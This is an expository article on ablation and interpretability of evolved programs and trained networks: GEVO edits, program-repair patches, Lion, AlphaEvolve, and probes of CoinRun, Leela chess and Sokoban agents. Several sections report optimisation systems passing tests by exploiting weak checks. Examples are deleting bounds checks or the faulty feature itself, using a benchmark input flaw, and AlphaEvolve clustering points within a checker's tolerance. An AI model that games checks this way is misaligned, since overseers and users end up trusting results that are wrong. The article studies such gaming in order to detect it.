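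Delta debugging guarantees that no remaining edit can be removed on its own, but some pairs may still be removable together. It removes the metres-and-feet pair only if both edits fall into the same group and the other edits in that group have no effect. Sorting the list so that edits to neighbouring lines are adjacent makes this more likely.

Both methods accept removals that look harmless on the tests, so the same tests make the trimmed program look better than it is. A removal might matter only for inputs missing from the tests, so the final measurement uses fresh inputs.

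### Seven changed lines in 50,000

Bowtie2 is a program that matches short stretches of DNA from a sequencing machine to the human genome. In *Improving Source Code with Genetic Programming*, Langdon and Harman (2014) used an evolutionary search to tune Bowtie2's 50,000 lines of C++ for one kind of data. The search could delete, move or insert existing lines, but not write new ones. The resulting version ran 70 times faster on average on the chosen task and gave slightly better matches.

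The change behind this gain is only seven lines long, so a person can compare it with later versions of Bowtie2. Langdon (2015), in *Performance of genetic programming optimised Bowtie2 on genome comparison and analytic testing*, found that Bowtie2's developers made three of the seven changes themselves over the next two and a half years, possibly without knowing about the evolved version. This is good evidence that those three are sound, because the developers had their own reasons for making them. The evolutionary search took about one day of computing.

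Langdon then tested the evolved changes on benchmark sequences of 100 to 400 bases, where the search had used 36. The median speed-up fell from a factor of 70 to 27%. The new program lost little accuracy on the shortest sequences and about two percentage points on the longest. Real 36-base sequences from a cancer institute had also given a speed-up of only 26%, so length doesn't explain the fall. Those sequences came in pairs, read from the two ends of a longer strand, and Bowtie2 handles pairs partly with code that the search had never run. The gain was also modest on unpaired benchmark sequences, so most of the 70-fold gain must have depended on something about the original data other than length or the lack of pairs.

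The developers' rediscovery also allowed an unplanned ablation. The newer release already contained three of the seven changes, so Langdon added only the other four. On paired sequences, all seven changes made the old release 23–30% faster, and the four made the new release 31–39% faster. The four changes are therefore enough for a gain of this size. However, the comparison is confounded by more than 700 other changes the developers made between the two releases.

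### From 1,394 edits to 17

GEVO is a tool that evolves programs for graphics processors (GPUs). It changes the low-level instructions of a *kernel*, a routine that runs on the GPU, and scores each version by how quickly it finishes with acceptable output. In *Understanding the Power of Evolutionary Computation for GPU Code Optimization* (2022), Liou, Awan and colleagues applied GEVO to ADEPT, a program that aligns DNA sequences. An expert had already tuned ADEPT by hand, but the evolved version, which contained 1,394 edits, ran 28.9% faster on one GPU.

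Liou and colleagues removed each edit in turn and left it out if the program slowed by less than 1%. Only 17 edits remained, and the program was still 28% faster than the original. This final measurement showed that the losses from the 1,377 removals had not added up to a large one. Such losses could have accumulated, as they did in the corner of Thompson's chip, because the team compared each removal with the program as trimmed so far, and each could have slowed it by almost 1%.

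To find which of the 17 edits interact, they measured each edit's gain by adding it alone to the original program, then by removing it alone from the evolved one. If the two figures agree, the edit works independently of the others. Five edits were independent. The other twelve either gave different figures or broke the program when added or removed alone. The five contributed 7% and the twelve 17%. These don't add up to 28%, probably because they are cuts in running time, while the 28% is a gain in speed. Together, the two cuts would leave 0.93 × 0.83 = 0.77 of the original running time, which makes the program about 30% faster.

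Testing all 4,096 combinations of the twelve interacting edits then showed that the most important group, made up of four edits, accounted for 88% of the gain from all twelve.

| Edit | Works alone? | Other edits it needs | Generation in which it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | None | Before 47 |
| 8 | No | 6 | 47 |
| 10 | No | 6 | 213 |
| 5 | No | 6, 8 and 10 | 221 |

Adding edits to the original program one at a time would have missed three of these four, because any of the three alone makes the program fail its tests. Removing them one at a time finds all four but greatly overstates edit 6's own gain, because edits 8 and 10 stop working without it. The table also helps explain why repeated searches gave uneven results. Ten runs on ADEPT produced gains from 10% to 33%, and the worst run found edits 6 and 10 but missed 8 and 5.

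Liou and colleagues expect this exhaustive testing to become impractical beyond about twenty edits.

### What the edits turned out to do

Liou and colleagues traced the surviving edits back to the source lines they came from, which took a lot of manual work. The four interacting edits changed how threads in ADEPT pass data to each other. The expert had used private registers, which are much faster than shared memory, for most of the threads, but a few threads could only use shared memory. The edits sent all the data through shared memory, and the program got faster. A likely reason is that threads in a group must execute the same instruction at the same time. When they take different branches, the whole group has to go through both, so the faster registers saved no time.

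Edit 5 shows how evolved code can mislead its reader. After the other three edits, no thread needed one area of shared memory any more. A programmer would have deleted the code that writes to it. The edit instead changes which thread does the writing, which gives the same gain as a deletion and serves no other purpose.

In other cases, reading an edit showed that the gain came from removing a safeguard. SIMCoV simulates how a virus spreads through a grid representing a slice of lung tissue. At every point, its kernel checked whether the neighbouring points lay inside the grid. These checks made up 31% of the kernel's instructions, and an evolved version without them ran 20% faster. It passed its tests on a 100 by 100 grid but crashed on a held-out 2,500 by 2,500 grid because it was reading memory outside the grid.

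Because Liou and colleagues knew which edit was at fault, they could keep most of the gain. They surrounded the grid with a border of extra points set to zero, so that reading past the edge was harmless, and the program was still 14% faster. From the edit, they could also see what the score alone didn't show, which was how much time the original program spent on checks that almost no grid point needed.

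Another evolved version of ADEPT ran 4% faster on a newer GPU because it removed a call that synchronises threads. The manufacturer's programming guide says to keep this call, but the program passed every test without it. Liou and colleagues could not say when the removal is safe, since the manufacturer doesn't publish how that GPU schedules its threads. Trimming can reveal such a removal but can't settle whether to accept it, because that depends on where the program will run.

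*GEVO* (2020), the paper that introduced the tool, describes a speedup that came from a flaw in the benchmark. The evolved version of a kernel that searches a tree-shaped index ran more than five times faster and had almost no code left, because one of the program's inputs already contained the positions it was supposed to find. New tests may not catch this kind of flaw. The researchers made their held-out tests by rerunning the generator that had made the original ones, so any flaw in how it builds inputs would be in both sets.

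The same paper describes edits that produce less error together than alone. In a program that models the temperature of a computer chip, the search could trade up to 1% error for speed. Three edits in the final version each produced an error of 0.3% alone, but together they kept the error below 0.1%. A trimming rule that only checks whether the error stays under 1% could discard an edit that keeps the error low. A better rule would keep any edit whose removal makes the speed or the error noticeably worse.

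In a program that trains a handwritten-digit classifier, the important edit changed one line, the test for when to stop. The evolved version stopped earlier, which made the kernel about three times faster, and accuracy on the test images rose from 98.37% to 98.5%. The paper does not explain this slight improvement. Stopping early should normally reduce accuracy, so the edit suggests checking for a loss. On a much larger set of digits, the evolved version took 121 minutes instead of 1,182, and accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.997%. This is little evidence of how accuracy would change on harder data.

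Some edits remain puzzling after trimming. One edit to a kernel repeats a write to memory that no later instruction reads. This should waste time, but the kernel ran 1% faster with it. The gain is close to the limit of what can be measured, since timings in the 2020 experiments varied by up to 1% between runs. Liou and colleagues suggest that programmers might remove an edit like this or design new tests for it.

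### Patches that passed by deleting the feature

In the GEVO experiments, the original program supplied the right answer for any input, so the researchers could generate as many tests as they wanted. This is not possible when the original program is faulty, as in automated program repair. There, a search starts with a program that fails at least one test and edits it until it passes them all. The edited code is called a *patch*.

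GenProg, an evolutionary repair system, had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects in real software. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) applied its 414 reported patches and reran the tests. Only 110 patches gave the right output for every test input. Of the 78 test scripts for the image library libtiff, 73 checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. The script that checked test results for the programming language PHP was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch that crashed PHP could count as a success.

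Qi and colleagues then read the 110 patches that passed. Five were correct, and these fixed 2 of the 105 defects. Many of the patches looked complicated, but 104 had the same effect as deleting one statement or block of code, or inserting one command that exits a function or the program early. The same was true of 37 of 44 patches from a second repair system and 22 of 27 from a third.

This usually happened because one test triggered the defect and no other test used the feature containing it, so a patch could pass every test by removing the feature. One patch removed a faulty check for numbers that are too large, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code. Another left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. A developer relying only on the tests would have accepted both patches.

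Trimming these patches would not have corrected them, but it would have reduced a complicated one to something close to a plain deletion, which a developer can judge quickly. Trimming keeps whatever the tests require, and here the tests required only that the faulty code stop running.

Stronger tests did not help GenProg repair the defects it had failed on either. When Qi and colleagues fixed the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again, it produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added tests that exposed those too, it produced none. They suggest that correct patches may be missing from the set of changes GenProg can make, or that the search may have no way to approach one gradually, because most of the faulty programs already passed all but one test and could improve only by passing that last one.

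Kali, a repair system that can only remove functionality, found correct patches for 3 defects and patches that passed the tests for 27, against 2 and 18 for GenProg. It is a useful baseline for any evolved repair, because a more elaborate search has added nothing if deleting code does equally well. Kali's three correct patches also show that deletion is sometimes the right fix, and even its incorrect patches often point to the exact lines that need changing.

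### Programs that a search wrote itself

When a search writes a program instead of editing one, there is no original code to restore, so trimming has to work on the program's statements. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) describes how researchers evolved Lion, an optimizer (a rule for adjusting a neural network's weights during training). They changed the candidate programs through random mutations, not with a language model. They deliberately kept redundant statements because these let several mutations combine into a larger change, although the extra statements also slowed down scoring and made the programs harder to analyse.

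To find the redundant statements, the researchers worked out which statements each output depends on:

1. Give every input an empty set, since it depends on no statement.
2. Go through the program in order. For each statement, combine the sets of the variables it reads, add the statement itself, and attach the result to the variable it writes.
3. Combine the sets of all the outputs. Every statement outside the combined set is redundant.

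Lines that don't affect a program's output can be removed without a test run. For example, suppose line 1 of a four-line program computes a from the input g, line 2 computes b from g, line 3 computes c from a, and line 4 computes d from b and c. If c is the only output, it depends only on lines 1 and 3, so lines 2 and 4 can be removed. On average, this trimming cut the evolved programs to about a third of their original length.

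Thompson pruned the wiring diagram using the same idea, and his grey cells showed that it can fail in hardware. It is much safer for software, because statements normally affect one another only through the variables they read and write. Running time is an exception. In the GEVO edit with the pointless write, tracing dependencies would have removed the write and made the program slightly slower.

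Tracing dependencies also keeps statements that feed into the output but hardly change it. *DiSciPLE* (2025), a method in which a language model combines and mutates programs to find patterns in scientific data, removes such statements in a second step. Each program returns a list of features, and a linear regression weights them to make the prediction. The method drops the features whose weights show they are redundant, then deletes the code that only those features used. It trims every new program this way before adding it to the population, so redundant code does not build up.

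A feature with a small weight may still be useful. A feature measured in millions can have a tiny weight and a large effect, so weights are comparable only if the features have similar ranges. Two features that carry the same information may also split the weight between them, which makes both look less important than they are. Removing a feature and refitting the regression avoids both problems.

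Lion's final rule is short enough to explain. It takes a weighted average of the current gradient (the direction that would most quickly increase the error) and a running average of earlier gradients, keeps only the sign of each number, and moves every weight by the same amount in the opposite direction. A reader can therefore predict that Lion needs a smaller learning rate, the setting that scales each step, than optimizers whose steps are often much smaller than the full learning rate. The settings in the Lion paper are consistent with this. The researchers used 0.0003 for Lion and 0.001 for AdamW, the standard optimizer, on one image-and-text model, and 0.0001 for Lion and 0.001 for AdamW on an image generator.

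A short, readable program can still be hard to explain. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, uses a language model to write many versions of a function, scores them and has the model improve on the best. One of its tasks was bin packing, where a program must fit items of different sizes into as few bins as possible as they arrive one at a time. The evolved functions beat the standard rules of thumb on the test problems. Julien Herrmann and Guillaume Pallez analysed such functions in 2025 and found that people could read the code, but even specialists could not readily say why it worked. They then wrote simpler algorithms for the same kinds of problem, which performed better and were easier to explain. The task therefore did not require the evolved functions' complexity, but removing statements from them one by one would not have led to the simpler algorithms.

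In other cases the result depends on a flaw in the program that checks it. In 2025 Terence Tao and his co-authors tried AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, on a large collection of mathematical problems. One asked for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. Their checker treated distances as equal if they agreed to within a small numerical tolerance, and AlphaEvolve placed many of the points so close together that the differences fell within it. The useful ablation here is to remove the tolerance, for instance by checking the distances with exact arithmetic, while leaving the evolved program unchanged. This would reject the clustered points but still accept a polygon that meets the condition.

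## Turning a list of necessary parts into a tested mechanism

After an experimenter removes the unnecessary lines from an evolved program, anyone who reads code can work out what the remaining lines do. A ranked list of neurons doesn't show what each neuron does, so the experimenter has to guess the function of a high-ranking neuron and then test that guess with an ablation that could prove it wrong.

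### Predicting the failure before the cut

Suppose the guess is that neuron 7 in the maze robot's network steers the robot away from the nearer wall by comparing the two distance sensors. The test has five steps:

1. Write the hypothesis down: which part does the job, what information it uses, and what the rest of the solution does with the result.
2. Predict which failure the cut will cause and which abilities will survive it. With neuron 7 clamped, the robot should run into the side walls of corridors but still turn towards a lamp.
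3. Predict the size of the failure. Removing the information altogether gives a yardstick. If the intact robot gets out in 95 of 100 runs, and in 30 with both distance sensors disconnected, then clamping neuron 7 should cost about 65 runs if all the distance information passes through it, and fewer if some takes another route.
4. Make the cut, and compare it with random cuts of the same size elsewhere in the network.
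5. Test whether the claimed parts are sufficient, either by clamping everything else or by replacing them with a hand-written rule such as "turn right if the left wall is nearer".

The experimenter can use the random cuts in step 4 to estimate how often an arbitrary cut would do at least as much damage as the predicted one. If r of m random cuts do, the estimate is (r + 1)/(m + 1), which is 0.01 when none of 99 random cuts does as much damage. If a small evolved network has fewer than 99 other neurons, the experimenter can cut each of them in turn.

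### Blinding an agent to one hazard

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) carried out most of these steps on an agent trained to play CoinRun, the game later used for the moved-coin tests. The agent's network had five convolutional layers, which scan the picture for patterns. Hilton and colleagues focused on the third layer, which had 32 channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers marking where on the screen a particular pattern appears.

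To find out which patterns mattered, they measured how much each number in that layer contributed to the critic's estimate of the agent's chances. They used a method called integrated gradients:

contribution = a × (average of ∇F(αa) as α goes from 0 to 1)

Here a is the layer's output, F is the rest of the network, which turns a into the estimate, and ∇F is how sharply the estimate responds to each number in a. ∇F is averaged from 0 up to a because this sensitivity changes as the signal grows. The contributions add up to F(a) − F(0). Hilton and colleagues then grouped channels that tended to contribute together into features, and labeled each feature by looking at the screen patches that activated it most strongly. The labels included "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "enemy moving left".

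Such labels depend on who assigns them. When two researchers independently rated the features of an agent trained on only 100 levels, one found 52.5% of them interpretable and the other 8.75%. They agreed more closely on agents trained on many levels, including the kind that Hilton and colleagues later edited.

The edit made the network blind to one feature. If v lists the feature's weight in each channel, the matrix

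P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes the part of any signal that points along v and leaves the rest alone. With two channels and v = (1, 0), for example, it turns the signal (3, 2) into (0, 2). Hilton and colleagues multiplied the next layer's incoming weights by P, so that layer no longer received the feature. In practice each feature lay almost entirely in one channel, so the edit was close to setting that channel to zero. They then ran each agent on 10,000 levels and counted what killed it.

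| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit raised buzzsaw deaths 34-fold without raising deaths of any other kind. The enemy edit did not change buzzsaw deaths, so each edit is a control for the other, as in the double dissociations that neurologists look for. The enemy edit was less specific, because deaths from enemies moving right also rose about eightfold. Hilton and colleagues point out that enemies can change direction, which may explain this increase. Repeating the test with enemies that never turn round would settle the question.

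The last row gives the predicted size, because an agent that could not detect buzzsaws at all should die from them about as often as the original agent did when they were invisible. By that measure, the edit produced (12.76 − 0.37)/(32.20 − 0.37), or 39%, of the rise in deaths expected from complete blindness to buzzsaws. By repeating the edit, Hilton and colleagues reached about 50% at best before the agent's other abilities suffered. The label was therefore right, but the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws that they did not find. Without the invisible buzzsaws for comparison, the 34-fold rise in deaths could easily have been taken as evidence that they had found the whole mechanism.

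### Looking for look-ahead in a chess network

A chess player can choose a move by recognising a familiar pattern or by looking ahead to what could happen next. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, normally looks ahead with a separate search program that tries out moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search program and tested whether the network alone looks ahead when it picks a move in a single pass.

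The network is a transformer that processes the 64 squares of the board the way a language model processes words. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it stores information about a future move on the squares that the move involves. They tested this on 22,500 puzzles that had one winning line and that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. The "third move" below is the player's follow-up after the opponent's reply.

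The measure of damage was the fall in the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that move. A fall of 1.88 lowers a move's probability from 50% to 13%.

| Intervention | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the signal on the third move's landing square, in one middle layer, with the signal from a slightly altered board | Log odds fall by 1.88 on average | The most influential of 61 other squares in each puzzle: 0.55 |
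| Zero the one number through which an attention head passes information from the third move's landing square to the first's | Fall of more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | Zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together: a much smaller effect |
| Block information leaving the third move's landing square in heads that follow the moves of that type of piece | Fall of at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles | Heads for other pieces, or a random square: little effect |

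The control in the first row is stricter than a random ablation because Jenner and colleagues compared the predicted square with the most damaging of 61 alternatives in every puzzle. The predicted square still mattered more than three times as much. In the second row, they removed one of about 1.5 million numbers of the same kind in the network.

A *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a fact from a network's internal signals, correctly identified the third move's landing square 92% of the time. On a copy of the network with random weights, it was right 15% of the time, so the probe was not computing the move by itself.

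The puzzles were atypical. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original collection. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also say they have no precise description of how the network looks ahead, and that they tested only one line of play at a time.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The attention head in the second row matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the third move goes elsewhere. It matters less in other puzzles, and when all three moves land on different squares, no single head stands out. Averaging over all the puzzles had hidden these differences. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh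 moves in the network, though the seventh was hard to read. In puzzles with two good lines, disturbing the squares of one line often led the network to pick the other, as one would expect if it weighs alternatives.

### A working mechanism that loses

Look-ahead found in a network may not decide its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) went through Leela layer by layer, each time zeroing everything the later layers add and reading out the move the network would then play. In many puzzles the readout from an intermediate layer was the winning move, but the full network played a different one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, in which nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate.

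They then repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the puzzles Leela failed and found that look-ahead was working there too. Zeroing the same single number still cut the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of these puzzles. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Knowing that Leela looks ahead is therefore not enough to predict whether it will solve a puzzle.

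Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a bias toward safe play. The winning move in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. They tested the idea by *steering*, which means adding a fixed vector to a layer's signals. A vector that made the network less responsive to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. It also raised the share solved in a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, a far larger gain than random vectors of the same size produced.

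The steering result supports a preference for safety, but the 71.7% is less specific evidence for it than it appears. With the same vector, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in which no layer had ever preferred the right move. Caution cannot have overridden a correct answer in those puzzles, so the vector probably makes the network bolder in general, which helps on puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how the network implements the preference.

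### Planning in Sokoban agents

In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied agents built on a recurrent network called DRC. The network has no built-in model of the game for simulating moves, but it plays as if it plans ahead. Its memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers.

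In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) defined planning in advance as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on them. They guessed that the plan would contain, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Probes could decode both directions much more accurately from the agent's memory than from the picture of the board.

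Decoding a plan from an agent's memory does not prove that the agent uses it, so Bush and colleagues tried to rewrite the plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's memory of each square on the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. The intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level using the long route. As a control, they added vectors of similar length from untrained probes.

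| Layer | Agent's route: trained | Agent's route: random | Box's route: trained | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% (±32.7) | 56.2% | 31.5% (±13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% (±36.8) | 72.7% | 30.9% (±25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% (±37.9) | 80.6% | 4.1% (±5.4) |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it. Their success also varied enormously, as the standard deviations in brackets show. A control using only one random vector could have seemed either ineffective or competitive, so an experimenter needs to test many.

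*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a similar agent contains a plan, which predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. The paper also explains that the agent often paces in circles at the start of a level because this gives the network extra time to compute before it commits to a push.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account so far in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels of one network's memory and classified 59 as "path channels", which hold the future route of a box or the agent. For instance, a strong signal on a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. The other 37 channels hold information such as target positions and the next action.

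If the path channels store the plan, erasing what they remember should hurt most. Taufeeque and colleagues set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute it from the current picture, which removes memory but keeps whatever the channel can work out afresh:

| Channels whose memory they erased | Fall in levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels, picked at random | 41.3% |
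| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row equalizes the number of cuts, because 59 cuts do more damage than 37 whatever the channels contain. Cutting the path channels still does four times as much damage. The other channels matter too, despite the small effect in the bottom row. They include the ones that pass on the next action, and when Taufeeque and colleagues overwrote the last of these, they could change the agent's move 99.7% of the time. These channels don't need to carry information from one step to the next, so a cut aimed at memory has little effect on them.

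Some of the weights between the channels extend a planned route by copying a "right" signal to the next square along, either forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Others let the stronger of two competing directions suppress the weaker. When a box could go down and then right, or right and then down, the network normally settled on one route within a few steps. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted that zeroing the weights linking the "down" and "right" channels would keep both routes active, and it did.

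They also predicted an improvement. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and on much larger ones its long routes faded out. If the copying weights build the routes, strengthening them should help, and multiplying them by 1.4 did let the agent solve a 40 by 40 level. (The network's last layers fit only small boards, so a simple probe had to read out the actions.) Although one level is a small sample, this is stronger evidence than another failure would be, because many careless changes break a network and few improve it.

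Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and they describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering. But they found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks trained from different random starts.

### Testing the whole explanation at once

Each of these cuts tests one claim, but an explanation of a whole behaviour makes many, including the claim that everything it leaves out is irrelevant. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) requires such an explanation to be an intelligible algorithm that faithfully simplifies the network's low-level detail.

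The simplest test keeps only the claimed parts and checks whether the behaviour remains. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) adds formal tests of whether a subnetwork preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains unnecessary parts. In two of the six subnetworks tested, all from earlier research, removing 20% of the connections hardly changed how well the subnetwork reproduced the model, so the published explanations had included parts that did little.

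Keeping the right parts does not show what information they carry. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe a stricter test in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. A hypothesis in this test is a claim about which signals inside a network could be replaced with signals from other inputs without changing the behaviour. The experimenter then makes every replacement that the hypothesis allows.

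Take the claim that the maze robot steers by two yes-or-no facts. Neuron A signals whether there is a wall within 30 cm on the left, neuron B does the same for the right, and nothing else matters. Scrubbing goes like this:

1. Pick a moment from the robot's runs, say with the left wall at 10 cm and the right wall at 80 cm.
2. For neuron A, pick another moment at random in which the left wall is also within 30 cm, and use A's output from then.
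3. For neuron B, separately pick a moment in which the right wall is also beyond 30 cm, and use B's output from then.
4. Give every other neuron its output from any random moment.
5. Work out the steering command, repeat for many moments, and measure how much worse the commands have become.

If neuron A signals the distance, step 2 may replace a reading of 10 cm with one of 28 cm, and the robot will turn too gently. The hypothesis then fails even though its list of neurons is correct. Clamping A would not have exposed the mistake, because the robot needs A under either account.

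A common way to score the result uses the loss L, a measure of error:

loss recovered = 100% × (L_random − L_scrubbed)/(L_random − L_intact)

L_random is the error when the network's outputs are shuffled among the inputs. If the intact network has an error of 2, the shuffled one 10 and the scrubbed one 4, the hypothesis recovers 75% of the gap between the shuffled and intact errors. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that developed the method, used it to refine explanations of how a small language model continues repeated text and how another model checks whether brackets balance.

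A high score can still mislead. A hypothesis that every detail of every input matters allows no exchanges, so it recovers 100% and explains nothing. Experimenters therefore have to compare vague hypotheses with more specific ones. A wrong hypothesis can also pass when two errors cancel. Suppose one part adds a signal g and another subtracts it, and the hypothesis is that neither matters. If the experimenter takes both replacements from the same random input, they still cancel and the behaviour survives. Taking them from different inputs would reveal the mistake. Scrubbing also combines signals that may never occur together, which carries the same risks as any other resampling.

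A test of this kind cannot generate the hypothesis it checks. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss a structure that exists.

### When there may be no list of parts

Every test so far assumes that the behaviour divides into jobs and that parts of the solution do them. Randall Beer, who has evolved small neural networks for simulated bodies since the early 1990s, starts from a different assumption. He treats the agent and its environment as two systems that continually change each other:

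dx/dt = A(x, S(e))  and  de/dt = E(e, M(x))

Here x is the state of the agent's network, and e is the state of its body and surroundings. S is what the sensors pass to the network, and M is what the motors pass to the body and surroundings. The behaviour is the path that x and e trace together, and in Beer's view it is a property of the two together. If so, it may be a mistake to look for the part of the agent that contains it.

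A robot in a corridor makes the point with very little mathematics. Let p be its distance to the right of the midline, h the small angle by which it is heading to the right, and v its speed. Its sideways movement is dp/dt = vh. Suppose its controller does one thing, turning the robot to the left in proportion to how far right it is, so that dh/dt = −kp. Putting the two together gives

d²p/dt² = −vk × p

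which describes a steady weave from side to side with period 2π/√(vk). Nothing in the controller goes back and forth. Feed it a constant p and the robot turns at a constant rate. Lesions would show that the sensor, the controller and the wheels are all necessary, which is true, and there would be no weaving part left to find.

This explanation makes predictions that a list of parts does not. At four times the speed, the period of the weaving should halve, whereas a robot that weaves because of an internal rhythm would keep the same period at any speed. If the experimenter records the sensor's readings and plays them back to the controller during a second run, the robot may follow the same path until someone nudges it, and then it will fail to correct itself.

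Beer evolved networks to make simulated insects walk. Some evolved with a sensor for the angle of the leg and stopped walking without it. Others evolved without the sensor and generated the stepping rhythm internally. A third group, which had the sensor only some of the time, could walk either way. For networks that relied on the sensor, Beer calculated the state in which the network would settle if the leg were frozen at each angle. As the leg swings, this resting state changes, and the network's activity follows it throughout the step. An experimenter can test this explanation by freezing the leg and checking whether the activity settles at the calculated state.

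In 2003 Beer published a full analysis of an agent that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. The agent first centres itself under the object, then moves from side to side, and finally either stays or moves away. Beer swapped the object's shape at different moments of its fall and recorded what the agent did, rather than searching for a neuron that identifies circles. Later swaps changed the outcome less, and there was no single moment at which the agent decided. He concluded that the discrimination takes place over the whole interaction, and traced how the agent's movements and sensor readings affect each other.

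The two approaches conflict less in practice than in principle. Beer's analysis of the circle-catcher also examines individual neurons to explain why the network responds as it does. He and Paul Williams later analysed one evolved agent twice, first by tracing the flow of information through it and then by studying its dynamics, and argued that the two accounts complement each other. Thompson and Layzell's argument that their chip returns to the same state a thousand times a second was dynamical, and it held even though they never identified the element that measures time.

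Whether to explain a solution by labeling its parts or by describing its dynamics depends partly on the solution. In the Sokoban agent, a channel keeps the same meaning from level to level, and cutting it has the effects expected from its label. A dynamical account is probably the better choice for a controller where the effect of each lesion changes with the robot's speed and position, and where no set of neurons much smaller than the whole is sufficient. But dynamical accounts are hard to scale. Beer's networks have about a dozen neurons, few enough to calculate where each possible sensor reading would lead, and nobody can do the same for a chess network with 109 million weights.

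## When dissection separates a legitimate mechanism from an artifact

Researchers who explain a solution, by labelling its parts or describing its dynamics, still need to know how often such explanations are right. They can find out by applying the same methods to a system whose workings they already know, because engineers designed it or they planted something in it themselves, and counting the mistakes. An evolved chip or a trained chess network can't be used for this test, because there is no known correct explanation to compare against.

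### Transistors that only one game needed

Jonas and Kording (2017) ran this kind of check in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using the transistor lesions already mentioned. They studied the MOS 6502, the Apple I's processor, which engineers understand at every level from its instructions down to its transistors. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulation of its 3,510 transistors that could start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording clamped one transistor at a time in the "on" state and recorded which games still drew their first picture.

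| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| One | 186 | 5% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of them is slightly off.)

The 6502 went on sale in 1975, before Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall existed, so its designers cannot have given a transistor the job of running one of these games, even though the bottom row appears to list transistors for each.

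A transistor with a general job, such as adding binary digits, can still look specific to one game. Suppose it helps carry a 1 from one binary digit to the next, and clamping it gives a wrong sum only for certain pairs of numbers. If Donkey Kong adds such a pair before showing its first picture and the other two games don't, only Donkey Kong fails. The lesion correctly shows that Donkey Kong needs this transistor to start, but not that the transistor's job is specific to Donkey Kong. Testing more games would add some transistors to the list of apparently game-specific ones and remove others, but it could never confirm the list, because the next game might need any of them.

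The 1,565 apparently useless transistors are no easier to interpret. Some may be idle while a game starts up, some may have a backup that does the same job, and some may matter only when clamped "off", a test Jonas and Kording did not run.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that lesions would have been more informative if the researchers could have controlled exactly which code the processor was running. If it had performed the same addition at every step, the fatal lesions would have pointed to the parts that do addition. Recording activity was misleading too. Some transistors' switching closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although the researchers knew that none of the five shown in the paper was directly related to it.

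Even a correct lesion result may explain very little. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagines a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those without a proper picture all have damage to the video card. She correctly concludes that the video card is necessary for the picture, but she still doesn't know how a computer works.

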